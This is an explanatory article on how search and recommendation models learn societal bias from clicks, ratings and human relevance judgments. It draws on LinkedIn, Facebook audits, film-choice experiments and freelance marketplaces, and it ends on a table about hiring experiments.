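# How search and recommendation models learn societal bias from clicks, ratings and human relevance judgments

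## What do search and recommendation models learn from?

Search engines, social media feeds, online marketplaces and job sites use machine-learning models to decide which items each user sees, and in what order. Engineers fit these models to records of human behaviour, such as the links people clicked, the films they rated, the job candidates they contacted and the grades that hired raters gave to web pages. Each record is a label, a signal that the model learns to predict. If people gave some items fewer clicks or lower marks because of the gender, race or religion of the person behind them, the labels contain societal bias. This is a systematic difference in treatment or portrayal that follows a social group trait and that the task does not justify. A model that predicts these labels accurately will also reproduce the bias.

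### One click, from the screen to the next ranking

Recruiting is a useful example because LinkedIn has published a good deal about how its search for job candidates works. *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn* (Ramanath, Inan and colleagues, 2018) describes a recruiter who types "software engineer" and "machine learning". The search engine maps these words to a standard job title and a standard skill, retrieves a few thousand matching profiles from more than 500 million, and passes them to a ranking model that scores each one. The recruiter then sees up to 25 candidates per page and can open a profile, bookmark it, save it to a hiring project or message the candidate. Each of these actions shows more interest than the one before.

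Suppose the recruiter opens the third profile but doesn't message the candidate. The site logs the search, the list of results and the click. In *From Query-By-Keyword to Query-By-Example*, Ha-Thuc, Yan and colleagues (2017) used logs like this to train a system that searched for people similar to a given "ideal candidate". They assigned a 5 to every candidate the recruiter had messaged, a 2 to those the recruiter had only clicked, and a 0 to those skipped. Recruiters pay to send messages, so the team took a message as strong evidence of a good match. Our third candidate's profile and the search would become a training example with the label 2. The team collected about 100,000 searches in two weeks and fitted a model to part of them. A click used in training therefore helps determine how the model ranks candidates when another recruiter runs a similar search. Clicks also affect rankings in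 a second way, because the model's inputs included how often people had clicked a profile in the past. This was among the five inputs that correlated most strongly with the labels.

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes a feedback loop in which users produce data, the data shape a model, and the model's output affects what users do next.

The log records what a recruiter did but not why. A recruiter may skip a candidate because the candidate lacks the skill, appears too far down the page to be noticed, or has a name or photograph that puts the recruiter off, and the label is 0 in each case. The labels also depend on which action counts as positive. Ramanath and colleagues trained on accepted messages, which require that a recruiter write and that the candidate reply positively. A more recent LinkedIn system, described in *A Scalable and Efficient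 Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), learned from 84 million examples of recruiter–candidate pairs and treated pairs in which nobody replied as negatives. Under either rule, a candidate cannot get a positive label unless a recruiter writes to them.

### Where labels come from

Clicks, viewing time, likes and purchases are implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that a platform logs while people use it. Google records, among other things, which link a user clicks, how long the user hovers over a link, and how quickly the user comes back from a page, according to the 2025 remedies opinion in the antitrust case against the company (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). One component of its search engine, Navboost, draws on 13 months of queries and clicks from users worldwide, which Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect.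 Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that such data are cheap to collect, arrive quickly and reflect what each user wanted at that moment. Liu and colleagues call member activity the industry standard for training data.

Implicit feedback is also ambiguous. A missing click may mean that the user never saw the item, not that they disliked it. Even a purchase is weak evidence of satisfaction. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) notes that many one-star and two-star reviews come from confirmed buyers.

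Those reviews are explicit feedback, which users give on purpose. People usually rate a film or product after trying it, so a rating can be more informative than a click, but rating takes effort and most users leave most items unrated. Users also don't choose at random which items to rate. Chen and colleagues describe a survey that compared ratings of randomly selected items with ratings of items users had picked themselves. Users tended to rate items they liked, and were more likely to rate items they found particularly good or bad. The platform can also influence ratings. In research that Adomavicius and colleagues review, experimenters artificially raised or lowered the predicted score shown to users, and users' own ratings then moved in the same direction.

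Relevance judgments come from paid or volunteer raters, who grade how well a document answers a query but have no personal stake in the search. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* reports that the company ran 719,326 search quality tests with external raters in 2023, and that the ratings "do not directly impact ranking". The court found, however, that search logs and raters' scores are the two main sources of data for Google's RankEmbed models, which help to rank results. These accounts can both be true if "directly" means that a grade does not move the page the rater looked at, since the grade can still help to train a model that ranks other pages later.

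Raters can assess results that no user has clicked, but Joachims and colleagues list several drawbacks. Expert judgments are expensive. Raters see only a pool of promising documents, and engineers usually count everything outside the pool as irrelevant. Raters must also guess what people meant by a query, which is hard when the query is short and nearly impossible when someone is searching their own files.

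Platforms mix these sources. LinkedIn's current people search learns from relevance grades and from logs of long profile views, connection requests, follows and messages (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026, *Semantic Search At LinkedIn*). An LLM judge, a large language model used in place of a human rater, assigns the grades. The job site Indeed also trains a candidate ranker on a language model's grades where it has too few logs, but observed outcomes override the grades where they exist (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking*). Academic research on recommenders relies much more on user data. *Annotation Practices in Societally Impactful Machine Learning Applications* (Sav, Demetriou and Liem, 2023) reviewed 100 highly cited papers and found that 86% used no data from human annotators. Most relied on user data that companies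 and other providers had released, and a third used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings.

### How a model turns labels into an order

Search engines mostly use learning to rank, which means training a model on labelled examples to order items for a query or user. Engineers describe each query-item pair with a set of numbers, such as how many of the required skills a candidate lists or how far away the candidate lives, and the model combines these numbers into one score. Training adjusts the model until its scores agree with the labels as closely as possible. For a new search, the system scores every item and sorts the items by score.

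A model can be trained to agree with its labels in several ways. Pointwise training compares each item's score with its own label. Pairwise training takes two candidates from the same search, one with a positive label and one without, and penalises the model unless the positive one scores clearly higher. Ramanath and colleagues chose the penalty max(0, 1 − *d*), where *d* is the positive candidate's score minus the other's. If the contacted candidate scores 2.0 and the other 1.5, *d* and the penalty are both 0.5. If the scores are reversed, the penalty rises to 1.5. Listwise training, which Ha-Thuc and colleagues used, optimises the order of whole lists. All three methods treat the label as the correct answer. If recruiters contacted a man and passed over an equally suitable woman, the pairwise penalty pushes the man's score up and the woman's down.

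Collaborative filtering, which Adomavicius and colleagues call the most widely used approach to recommendation, can work without descriptions of the items. It starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, where a few cells hold labels and the rest are empty. If two recruiters both saved candidates 1 and 2, and one of them also saved candidate 3, the system recommends candidate 3 to the other.

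A common way to do this at scale is matrix factorisation. The system gives every user and every item a short list of numbers and predicts a label by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For a user with (2, 1) and a film with (1.5, 1), the predicted rating is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4. Training adjusts the lists until the predictions fit the filled cells, and the system then uses the same lists to predict the empty ones. Ha-Thuc and colleagues applied this to a table of LinkedIn members and their skills, reasoning that someone who knows machine learning and information retrieval probably knows learning to rank too, even if their profile omits it. If recruiters saved men more often than equally suitable women, the fitted numbers can reflect that pattern even if the table has no column for gender.

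### Seeing an item and liking it

Whether a click is good evidence of relevance depends on how clicks come about. The standard account is the examination hypothesis, which *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) traces to work on advertisements by Richardson and colleagues:

P(click) = P(the user examines the item) × P(the user finds the item attractive, having examined it)

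Whether users examine a result depends heavily on its position. Eye-tracking studies show that people look at the top of a list more than at the bottom, which produces position bias, the tendency to click higher results whatever their quality. Suppose two candidates are equally good, and 20% of the recruiters who examine each one click. If 90% of recruiters examine the top position and 30% examine the fourth, 18% will click the top candidate and 6% the fourth. A raw click rate therefore understates a result's relevance whenever some users do not examine it. *Position bias in features* (2024) derives this in general form.

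Societal bias can affect the attraction term. Suppose each candidate is shown in the top position, and 20% of the recruiters who examine the man find him attractive enough to click, but only 15% of those who examine the equally qualified woman do. The click rates are then 18% and 13.5%, and position does not explain the gap. In *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness*, Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues (2024) call this group membership bias, the tendency of users to value equally relevant items less, or more, because of the group they belong to. They limit the term to tasks with a shared standard of merit, such as hiring or college admission. In a search for a roommate, relevance depends on personal preference, so a lower click rate does not show that the label is wrong.

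Engineers can correct a dataset for position bias and still leave all of its group membership bias in place. Ha-Thuc and colleagues removed position bias from their training data by randomly shuffling the top 100 results before recruiters saw them. Shuffling gives every candidate in that set the same average chance of being seen, but it doesn't change how recruiters react to the candidates they see. Inverse propensity weighting by position, which gives more weight to clicks in positions that few users examine, has the same limitation.

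An item's relevance and its chance of being seen are not always independent. *A General Framework for Pairwise Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) gives the example of personal search, where the system already places relevant items in more visible positions. Position also carries societal bias into the new labels if an earlier model ranked women lower, because fewer recruiters then examine them.

### Measuring a list of four

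Research on ranking often uses two measures. Exposure is the share of user attention that an item or group receives from its positions in the ranking. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) measures, from 0 to 1, how close a ranking comes to the ideal order, giving the top positions the most weight. Both need a weight for each position, often 1/log(1 + position). This formula is a convention, and real attention may fall off faster or slower.

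Suppose a system ranks two men and two women for a job. One man and one woman are strong candidates, each with a true relevance of 3, and the other two are weak, each with a true relevance of 1.

| Position | Candidate | Relevance | Weight (log base 2) | Share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong man | 3 | 1.00 | 39.0% |
| 2 | Weak man | 1 | 0.63 | 24.6% |
| 3 | Strong woman | 3 | 0.50 | 19.5% |
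| 4 | Weak woman | 1 | 0.43 | 16.8% |

Dividing each weight by their total, 2.56, gives the exposure shares. The men receive about 64% and the women 36%, although the two groups are equally relevant. NDCG divides the list's weighted sum of relevance grades by that of the ideal order. The list's sum is 3 × 1.00 + 1 × 0.63 + 3 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.43 = 5.56. The ideal order puts both strong candidates on top and yields 5.82. NDCG is therefore 5.56 divided by 5.82, or 0.955, a high score even though the list places a weak man above a strong woman.

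Swapping positions 2 and 3 raises NDCG to a perfect 1, but men still get 59% of the exposure because someone has to be ranked first. Over many searches, exposure evens out if women rank first as often as men, but the gap persists if the system breaks every tie in favour of men, even though NDCG is 1 in every search.

A bigger problem is that researchers seldom know the true relevance, so they compute NDCG from labels. Suppose the labels for the women are too low, with a 1 for the strong woman and a 0 for the weak one. The original list, with both men on top, then gets a perfect NDCG of 1.

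### Who can be harmed

Job candidates are the clearest example because the items being ranked are people. Vardasbi and colleagues describe four applicants from two groups that are equally relevant on average and receive almost equal exposure. Employers select applicants from one group less often because they believe the other group suits the job better. A system that learns from those selections will underrate the group selected less often, whose members lose views, messages and perhaps interviews.

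When a music service or online shop ranks songs or products unfairly, the musicians, authors and sellers behind them reach fewer people and earn less. Societal bias is harder to tell apart from popularity here. Chen and colleagues note that users interact more with popular items, so these items carry more weight in training and get recommended more, which can hold back a newcomer from any group.

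Other people suffer from how results portray them. If an image search for a profession returns almost only men, women in that profession are worse off whether or not they use the search engine or appear in its index. Vardasbi and colleagues cite research finding that search output tracked gender bias in society and that seeing biased results shaped users' ideas and decisions.

Finally, some users can get poorer service than others. Adomavicius and colleagues imagine a general film recommender trained only on teenagers' ratings of horror films, which would give everyone else bad recommendations. Liu and colleagues checked for this harm at LinkedIn by comparing how accurately their model predicted job applications across groups, and found similar accuracy for women and men who were urgently looking for work. This is a useful test of service, but it treats the recorded applications as the standard.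 If a site had shown women fewer senior jobs and they had applied for fewer as a result, a model could predict both groups' applications equally well and keep showing women fewer senior jobs.

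## Why can clicks carry a bias that users do not report?

Some recruiters who click on fewer women than equally qualified men may prefer to hire men. Others may have no such preference but react to a name or photograph before considering the candidate, and the click log looks the same in both cases.

Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Stereotypes come to mind quickly, and people can overrule them given enough time and motivation. Someone who scrolls through hundreds of items a day may therefore leave a more prejudiced record than their considered answers would suggest. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) worked out what this would mean for ranking models, then tested it with film choices and audits of Facebook. By "preferences" they mean what people choose or report on reflection, though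 they accept that nobody can know for certain what a person truly wants (Becker Friedman Institute summary). Deliberate preferences can be prejudiced too, but they study the extra bias that comes from choosing quickly.

Some independent evidence supports the premise. Maeda and Hashimoto (2020), in *Time Pressure and In-group Favoritism in a Minimal Group Paradigm*, placed people in artificial groups and had them play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if both cooperate but each does better by not cooperating. Players favoured their own group when they decided intuitively, but not when the researchers made them deliberate. However, cooperating in a game is not much like clicking on a post.

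Several recent papers make the broader point that clicks do not always match preferences. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes recommenders that predict clicks while their designers hope to identify preferences, and *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar case. Ludwig and Mullainathan also co-wrote the Facebook study, so these papers do not independently confirm it. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) repeats the claim that behavioural data over-represent fast, emotional reactions, especially where the volume of actions is high.

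### A discount for the out-group

The model in the Facebook study extends one from *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), in which users with inconsistent preferences can spend long sessions on a platform and get very little out of them. Agan and colleagues add a discount for content from the out-group:

P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *u* × (1 − *b* × *g*)

Here *u* is the item's utility, meaning how much the user would value it on reflection. The marker *g* is 1 if the item comes from the out-group and 0 if it comes from the user's own group. The discount *b* is larger for fast choices than for slow ones, and may be zero for slow ones.

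Suppose a user values two posts equally, each with a utility of 1. The user clicks the own-group post 73% of the time. The out-group post gets a click 71% of the time when the user chooses slowly and applies a discount of 0.1, and 65% of the time when the user chooses fast and applies a discount of 0.4. If a platform sorts by clicks, own-group posts rise above equally valued out-group posts, and they rise further if the clicks came from fast choices. More data will not correct this, because a model that predicts the fast clicks perfectly will reproduce the whole discount.

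The formula multiplies the utility *u* of an out-group item by a number below 1. When *u* is negative, meaning that the user clicks less than half the time, this moves *u* closer to zero and raises the chance of a click. Subjects in the film experiments chose fewer than one in five of the films they saw, so under a literal reading of the formula, the discount would help out-group films. Subtracting a fixed amount from the utility of out-group items would avoid the problem and leave the rest of the argument intact.

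### How a ranker can show more bias than the clicks

Agan and colleagues also argue that a ranker can favour the own-group more than the clicks did, for two reasons.

Averaging can spread a bias to posts and users it didn't come from. A new post has no clicks yet, so the ranker predicts its click rate from similar posts. Suppose users skip out-group posts about politics but not those about pets, and the ranker's inputs don't record the topic. The ranker will then rank all out-group posts lower, including those about pets. A ranker that pools data across users can also apply some users' reactions to others who don't share them. Agan and colleagues compare this to stereotyping.

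Averaging also removes noise, so a small group difference decides more comparisons. In the paper's simulation of this effect, own-group items have a click rate 0.01 higher on average. Click rates also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.01 from features available to the ranker and 0.05 from features that are not. A randomly chosen own-group item has a higher actual click rate than a randomly chosen out-group item about 55% of the time. A ranker that has learned the pattern predicts a higher rate for the own-group item about 76% of the time, because its predictions leave out the variation from the unavailable features.

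The second reason is that a ranking depends only on the order of the predictions, not on how far apart they are. If five own-group items have a predicted click rate of 18.1% and five out-group items have 18.0%, the ranker puts all five own-group items on top. A difference of 0.1 percentage points then produces a five-slot gap in average position, 3 against 8.

### Choosing films against the clock

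To test the model, Agan and colleagues built a film-choice task in which they controlled both the group signal and the time pressure. Subjects recruited online saw recommendations three at a time, each with a line such as "Amanda A. recommends...", and could click to read the full review. They had to pick four films from a pool of 42 and would get a link to watch one of them. The reviews were real, but the researchers randomly assigned the recommenders' names, which signaled race and gender, so a good film was as likely to carry one name as another.

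The researchers also randomly assigned time pressure. They told rushed subjects that they had five minutes and that this was not much time, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. Unrushed subjects had 15 minutes, which they were told was plenty, and a slower clock. The difference in time spent was modest in the first experiment, where rushed subjects averaged 3.8 minutes and unrushed subjects 5.7.

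The first experiment had 981 subjects, with a racial mix intended to match the US population, and the second had 753 subjects, all white men. For each experiment, the team trained one ranker on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed choices. Each ranker was a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It used ten inputs, including the race and gender of both the recommender and the subject, to predict whether the subject would choose a film. The team trained on 70% of the subjects in each condition and tested both rankers on the same remaining subjects, so differences between the rankings came from the training data.

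| Experiment | Condition | Own-group advantage in choices (percentage points) | Own-group advantage in the ranker trained on them (slots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unrushed | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| First | Rushed | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Second | Unrushed | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Second | Rushed | 0.5 | 3.3 |

These figures come from the paper's regressions. The first experiment fits the theory well. Rushing raised the own-group advantage by a statistically significant 2.1 points, and the ranker trained on rushed choices favoured own-group recommenders by more than twice as many slots as the ranker trained on unrushed choices. There was also some bias without the rush. The unrushed gap, which is 0.9 points in the regressions but 1.4 in the running text, is significant only at the 10% level, and the ranker trained on unrushed choices had a small but significant own-group advantage. Agan and colleagues write that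 the name mattered only in the rushed condition, but their results fit better with deliberation reducing the bias than removing it. Their model allows for this, since the slow discount need not be zero.

The second experiment fits the theory less well. Neither gap in choices was statistically significant, and the rushed gap was the smaller one. (The text describes the rushed gap as 12% of the out-group rate, but it is about 4% based on the regression figures.) The estimates were imprecise, so advantages of more than 2 points remained possible in both conditions. Yet both rankers clearly favoured own-group recommenders, and the one trained on rushed choices did so more.

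Agan and colleagues take this as evidence that a ranker can show a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves. But the subjects in the training data may have picked a few more own-group films by chance, and the random forest could have fit that accident and applied it to every test user. The gap in the rankings and the harm to out-group recommenders would still be real, but the gap would be weak evidence about whether people in general are biased. Training the ranker again on new groups of subjects would help distinguish the two explanations.

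"Own-group" is also defined unusually broadly here, as any recommender who shares the subject's race or gender. For the white men in the second experiment, a Black man and a white woman both count as own-group, and only women of colour are out-group. About 85% of the films these men saw carried an own-group name. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about race or gender separately.

A larger study was planned and may be under way. Agan's (2025) trial registration, *Automating Automaticity*, which shares the paper's title, describes two new film experiments with 1,600 white men each. Rushed subjects get five minutes in one and one minute in the other, because the team does not know how fast people must go before they feel stress or act automatically. The 11 July 2025 version described only one experiment and gave no time limit for rushed subjects. The 18 July version added the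 second experiment, both time limits and plans to look at race and gender, on the last day planned for running the study. Each experiment could detect an effect of rushing of 2.1 points, the same size as in the original experiment. The registration still lists the study as "in development" and has no results. In April 2026, the EconPapers index listed only the February 2023 working paper by Agan and colleagues, with no journal version.

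### The double penalty

If a ranker moves out-group content down, fewer users see it. If the users who do see it are also less likely to choose it, the result is what Agan and colleagues call a "double penalty". For example, an out-group film that is 80% as likely as an own-group film to reach a user's screen, and 80% as likely to be chosen once it is there, will get 64% as many choices.

A third film experiment tested this with 757 white men, all of whom were rushed. Half saw the films in random order. The other half saw them in the order produced by a ranker trained on the rushed choices from the second experiment. That ranker placed films recommended by members of the subject's own group 8.3 slots higher on average, about the same boost as a film got for being in the subject's favourite genre. Under random order, subjects chose own-group films 0.8 points more often, which was not statistically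 significant. The ranker's order increased that gap by 3.5 points.

This is good evidence that a biased ranking changes what people choose, but it does not isolate the effect of position. The researchers told subjects in the ranked condition that the films appeared in order of "what we think you'd like most", so some may have chosen films near the top because they trusted the ranking, rather than just because they stopped reading there.

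Davenport's dissertation, *Essays on Imperfect Humans and Imperfect Algorithms* (2022), which includes an earlier version of the study, gives a reason the problem may last. People who notice a gap between what they want and what they do can change their habits or surroundings. A ranker that learns only from behaviour can't detect that gap, and it makes the gap harder for people to notice because it controls what they see. This is one way the feedback loop between recommendations and behaviour can start.

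### Two Facebook rankings

Film choices in an experiment may not generalise to commercial platforms, so Agan and colleagues also compared two of Facebook's rankings. News Feed orders posts, and users react to many of them with little at stake. People You May Know suggests new friends, a choice that users make less often and with more at stake. In a survey, 300 people reported more deliberation about friend suggestions than about posts on all nine measures, including mental effort, gut feeling and time. The differences ranged from 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations. If fast behaviour makes labels more biased, News Feed should favour the user's own group more than People You May Know does.

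Between March and October 2020, 662 US users shared their screens with an enumerator in a video call. They scrolled through the first 60 posts in their News Feed and rated each post by a person on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). The enumerator recorded the poster's apparent race. Of these users, 436 also went through 60 friend suggestions and rated how familiar each person was. The team recruited another 200 users in India, where it grouped people as Hindu or Muslim based on the religion their names suggested.

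The researchers then estimated how much higher Facebook placed own-group items when the user had given them the same rating.

| Ranking | Own-group advantage (slots) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| News Feed, US | 1.19 | 0.78 to 1.60 |
| People You May Know, US | −0.24 | −0.66 to 0.19 |
| News Feed, India | 1.11 | 0.33 to 1.89 |
| People You May Know, India | 0.15 | −0.53 to 0.83 |

Users' stated preferences had only a modest effect on News Feed ranking. In the US, a post that a user rated one standard deviation higher appeared 1.69 slots higher. The advantage for posts from the user's own group was about 70% as large, at a little over one slot in 60. Own-group posts in the lowest quarter of users' ratings ranked about as high as out-group posts in the next quarter up. Davenport reports that, at equal ratings, own-group posts were up to 25% more likely to be among the first five.

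US users, however, rated own-group and out-group posts almost identically on average, and the differences in India were small. Agan and colleagues conclude that a ranker which learns from quick decisions can become biased even if its users have no explicit bias.

The evidence that News Feed is biased is stronger than the evidence that People You May Know is not. The two rankings differ clearly in the US sample, but in India the difference falls just short of statistical significance if we treat the two estimates as independent, and the interval for People You May Know includes advantages almost as large as the one in News Feed. The US sample was also unusual, with an average age of 27, about 68% women and close to 40% Asian users. When the team reweighted it to match the US population, the News Feed estimate stayed at 1.19 slots, but the People You May Know estimate rose to 0.35, with a margin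 of error of almost 0.9.

Agan and colleagues also looked for the double penalty on Facebook. Own-group posts made up 44.7% of the posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that News Feed showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten they had liked, reacted to or commented on. These shares may not have a common base, so the increase may not mean that bias grows at each step. Own-group members wrote 60.1% of all the posts from people in the sample, so the first two shares only make sense if they also count posts from companies. Based on the paper's counts of posts by people alone, the own-group share is about 60% in the top quarter of users' ratings and 63% in the first ten News Feed positions.

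If the 59.9% also leaves out companies, it is no higher than the share of own-group posts in the whole feed and shows no sign of a second penalty. If it includes companies, the penalty could be substantial. Davenport's earlier version compared each share with a base rate and still found that own-group posts were more over-represented in users' reactions than at the top of the feed, though with wide margins of error. The data on reactions come from only about 100 users. The film experiment is better evidence for the double penalty.

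### Other explanations for the Facebook gap

The audit treats a user's rating as the standard and any remaining gap as bias, so its result depends on whether users rated honestly. They gave their ratings to an enumerator who could see their screen, and may have wanted to seem fair. *Picturing Perceptions* (2026), which presents a toolkit for measuring bias, warns that people regulate their answers when they have time to deliberate, so slow measures can understate bias. Agan and colleagues partly intend this, because they want a standard that excludes automatic reactions. The objection is more serious if users consciously prefer posts from their own group and hide it. News Feed would then be showing them what they want, and their clicks would be a more accurate label than their ratings.

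Agan and colleagues reply that subjects didn't know the study was about race. When 50 of them were asked what they thought its purpose was, none mentioned race or bias. The team also argues that to hide a preference, subjects would have had to keep a running tally of their ratings for each group over 60 posts. This argument is weaker, since a subject could just add a point whenever an out-group friend appeared. Finally, they argue that politeness should have distorted the results for People You May Know as well. But subjects there were asked how familiar a person was, which is closer to a matter of fact and gives them less reason to be polite. This also means that the People You May Know audit holds familiarity constant, while the other audit holds preference constant.

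Users also rated only posts that Facebook had selected. If Facebook had held out-group posts to a higher standard, users should have rated the ones it selected above own-group posts. The ratings were equal, so they show no sign of this, but nobody rated the posts that Facebook left out. The test of People You May Know has the same limitation. About 58% of the people suggested in the US were of the user's own race, and the audit covered only the order in which they appeared.

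Enumerators judged posters' race from what they saw on the screen. When they judged the subjects' own race the same way, they matched the subjects' self-reports 85% of the time, under a strict rule that counted any difference in a multiracial answer as a mismatch. Random mistakes would usually make a real gap look smaller, so they are unlikely to explain the News Feed result.

Friendship is a more plausible alternative explanation. If users have closer ties with friends of their own race, News Feed may be responding to years of comments and visits. The researchers checked whether relatives explained the gap and found an own-group advantage of 1.16 slots among posts from non-relatives. But that comparison does not separate close friends from distant acquaintances. Ratings of individual posts may not capture closeness either, because a user can be close to someone and still want to skip some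 of their posts.

The two rankings also differ in much more than how quickly people act. One orders posts from existing contacts and the other suggests new ones, and outsiders don't know which signals Facebook trained either of them on. Agan and colleagues acknowledge this, and Davenport presents the film experiments as the answer, because in those the researchers varied the time pressure at random and built the rankers themselves. Relying on the experiments for this is reasonable, but the claim about speed then rests mainly on the first one, since the second did not find more bias in rushed choices. The audits are good evidence that News Feed favoured users' own groups beyond their stated preferences in 2020, but they don't show how much of that came from quick reactions.

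### Correcting for fast behaviour

Agan and colleagues propose two ways to correct a ranker, the first of which uses surveys. A platform asks a small sample of users how much they want to see particular items, then trains a second model to predict the difference between these answers and users' behaviour. The platform adds this predicted difference to the original click prediction and ranks items by the total, which is an estimate of the preference itself. Platforms have far more clicks than survey answers, so the original model learns from all the clicks and the second only has to learn the difference.

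The platform wouldn't need to know anyone's race or religion. A ranker can only disfavour a group through inputs that partly reveal who belongs to it, and the second model can use the same inputs to find the bias. But the sample may need to be larger than the proposal suggests. The US audit used ratings of 28,747 posts to estimate a single average gap to within about 0.4 slots. Any politeness in users' answers would also distort the method's results.

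The second correction needs no stated preferences, because platforms record several kinds of behaviour and some take more thought than others. Agan and colleagues surveyed 576 adults and found that, within the same platform, people reported very different levels of care over actions such as scrolling past a post, sharing it or following someone. They also cite a New York Times report that TikTok ranked videos by a weighted sum of predicted likes, comments and playing time, which mixes fast and slow behaviour. If out-group items do worse on a fast behaviour than on a slower one, the platform can treat the gap as a sign of automatic bias and extrapolate to what users would choose with full deliberation.

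The extrapolation requires knowing how much more biased the fast behaviour is. Suppose that, on a comparable scale, out-group videos trail in-group videos by 10 points in viewing and 6 in comments. If automatic bias affects viewing twice as much as commenting, it accounts for 8 of the 10 points and 4 of the 6, leaving a gap of 2 points in deliberate preference. If it affects viewing three times as much, it accounts for 6 points and 2 points, leaving a gap of 4. Surveys about mental effort can show which behaviour is more automatic, but they don't supply this ratio. People may also comment for reasons that have little to do with how much they value a video, such as knowing the person who made it, and the correction would wrongly treat the effect of those reasons as a difference in bias.

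A simpler step is to give more weight to slower behaviour. LinkedIn's early candidate search scored messages above clicks, although its engineers had the cost of a message in mind rather than how fast people act. If Agan and colleagues are right, such a label should carry less automatic bias than clicks alone, but it would still contain any prejudice that survives deliberation.

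## Do star ratings and hiring choices carry bias?

Rating a worker or deciding whom to hire usually takes more thought than clicking on a post. If haste were the only source of bias in labels, ratings and hires should be largely unbiased. Online marketplaces are a good place to check, because they show customers' ratings on each worker's profile and can use ratings and hires to rank workers.

### Ratings on TaskRabbit and Fiverr

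Hannák, Wagner and colleagues (2017) collected about 13,500 worker profiles from TaskRabbit and Fiverr in late 2015 for *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*. TaskRabbit workers do physical jobs such as cleaning and moving, and Fiverr workers sell online services such as logo design. Customers rated TaskRabbit workers with a thumbs up or down, and Fiverr workers with one to five stars. Workers did not state their gender or race, so two raters judged both from each profile photograph, much as a customer would.

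The team then compared TaskRabbit workers with similar records, controlling for completed tasks, time on the site, recent activity and "Elite" status. They also controlled for ratings when comparing numbers of reviews, and vice versa. White women received 10% fewer reviews than comparable white men. Black workers received lower ratings than white workers, although the raw averages were close, at 0.97 and 0.98 out of 1. A gap of one percentage point could still matter, because TaskRabbit gave its Elite badge to very active workers with 98% positive reviews.

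The gaps on Fiverr were larger. Black workers had 38% fewer reviews than white workers, and their average rating was 3.0 stars against 3.3. Women received slightly higher ratings than men. The paper's summary reports higher ratings for Asian workers too, but its regressions show lower ones. The median rating of workers without a profile picture was 0, which is impossible on a scale from one to five, so the averages seem to count unrated workers as zeros. Part of the racial gap in ratings may therefore come from Black workers who had no ratings, rather than bad ones. The Fiverr analysis also didn't control for completed jobs, so Black workers may have had fewer reviews because fewer customers hired them or because customers reviewed them less often.

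None of these comparisons measures how well anyone did the job. A customer who gives a low rating may have received worse service, or may have judged the same service more harshly. Regressions can only control for what the researchers observe, and Hannák and colleagues could see workers' profiles but not their work. They also didn't know where customers lived. If customers prefer to hire someone from their own town and most workers there are white, this preference will look like racial bias.

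Zheng (2025), in *Unmasking Hiring Bias*, analysed 12,799 profiles on Freelancer.com and found that women had 51% higher odds than men of falling short of a perfect five-star record. Review counts, rather than bias, could explain this gap, because women also had 19% more reviews and every review is another chance to lose a perfect record. The regression included only gender and country, not the number of reviews. Freelancers from the United States had 56% fewer reviews than those from India and were more likely to have a perfect record, which fits the same explanation.

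### From ratings to search results

Hannák and colleagues also recorded where workers appeared in search results. On TaskRabbit, Black men and white women ranked lower than white men with similar records, while Black women and Asian workers ranked higher. Which groups ranked lower varied by city. The researchers think the search algorithm probably learned from customers' behaviour, including their ratings, reviews and clicks.

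Their results give only limited support to this explanation. The comparison of search ranks controlled for average ratings and numbers of reviews, so the remaining gaps probably came from something else, such as clicks or the hours when workers were available. On Fiverr, where the rating gaps were larger, the researchers found no significant link between search rank and race, gender or any other variable, including ratings. The study therefore found racial gaps in feedback on both sites and in search rank on one, but it did not show that the feedback gaps caused the gaps in rank.

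### Hiring from matched profiles

Experiments can rule out differences in service by giving candidates equal records. Zheng had a language model write freelancer profiles with matching ratings, prices and completion rates, and gave them male or female names typical of India or the United States. Participants chose whom to hire from two profiles at a time. They chose the woman in 52% of comparisons between a woman and a man from the same country, which is not significantly different from 50%. They chose American men over Indian men 61% of the time, and American women over Indian women 55% of the time. Some of this preference may reflect expectations about language or time zones rather than prejudice.

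Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Race, Gender and Beauty*, used photographs instead of names. They asked 206 people to hire for a job that required mathematics. In each of 12 rounds, participants chose one candidate from a list of two, four or eight. The researchers then picked one hire at random and paid the participant a dollar for every difficult question that hire had answered correctly. They drew the photographs at random, matching only for gender, so a candidate's apparent race had no connection to their score.

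Compared with white candidates, Black candidates had 16% lower odds of being hired and Asian candidates had 23% higher odds. Women had about 60% higher odds than men. Leung and colleagues suggest that participants guessed the study was about gender and overcorrected, so this gap may not reflect how employers behave outside a study.

The team also varied what participants saw. A third saw no past scores, a third saw each candidate's score on a set of easy questions, and a third saw only a chart of how men and women had scored as groups.

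| Design | Black candidates' hiring odds compared with white candidates' | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| No scores | 2% higher | No |
| Each candidate's own score | 16% lower | No |
| Scores by gender | 32% lower | Yes |
| Two candidates per list | 8% lower | No |
| Four candidates per list | 12% lower | No |
| Eight candidates per list | 25% lower | Yes |

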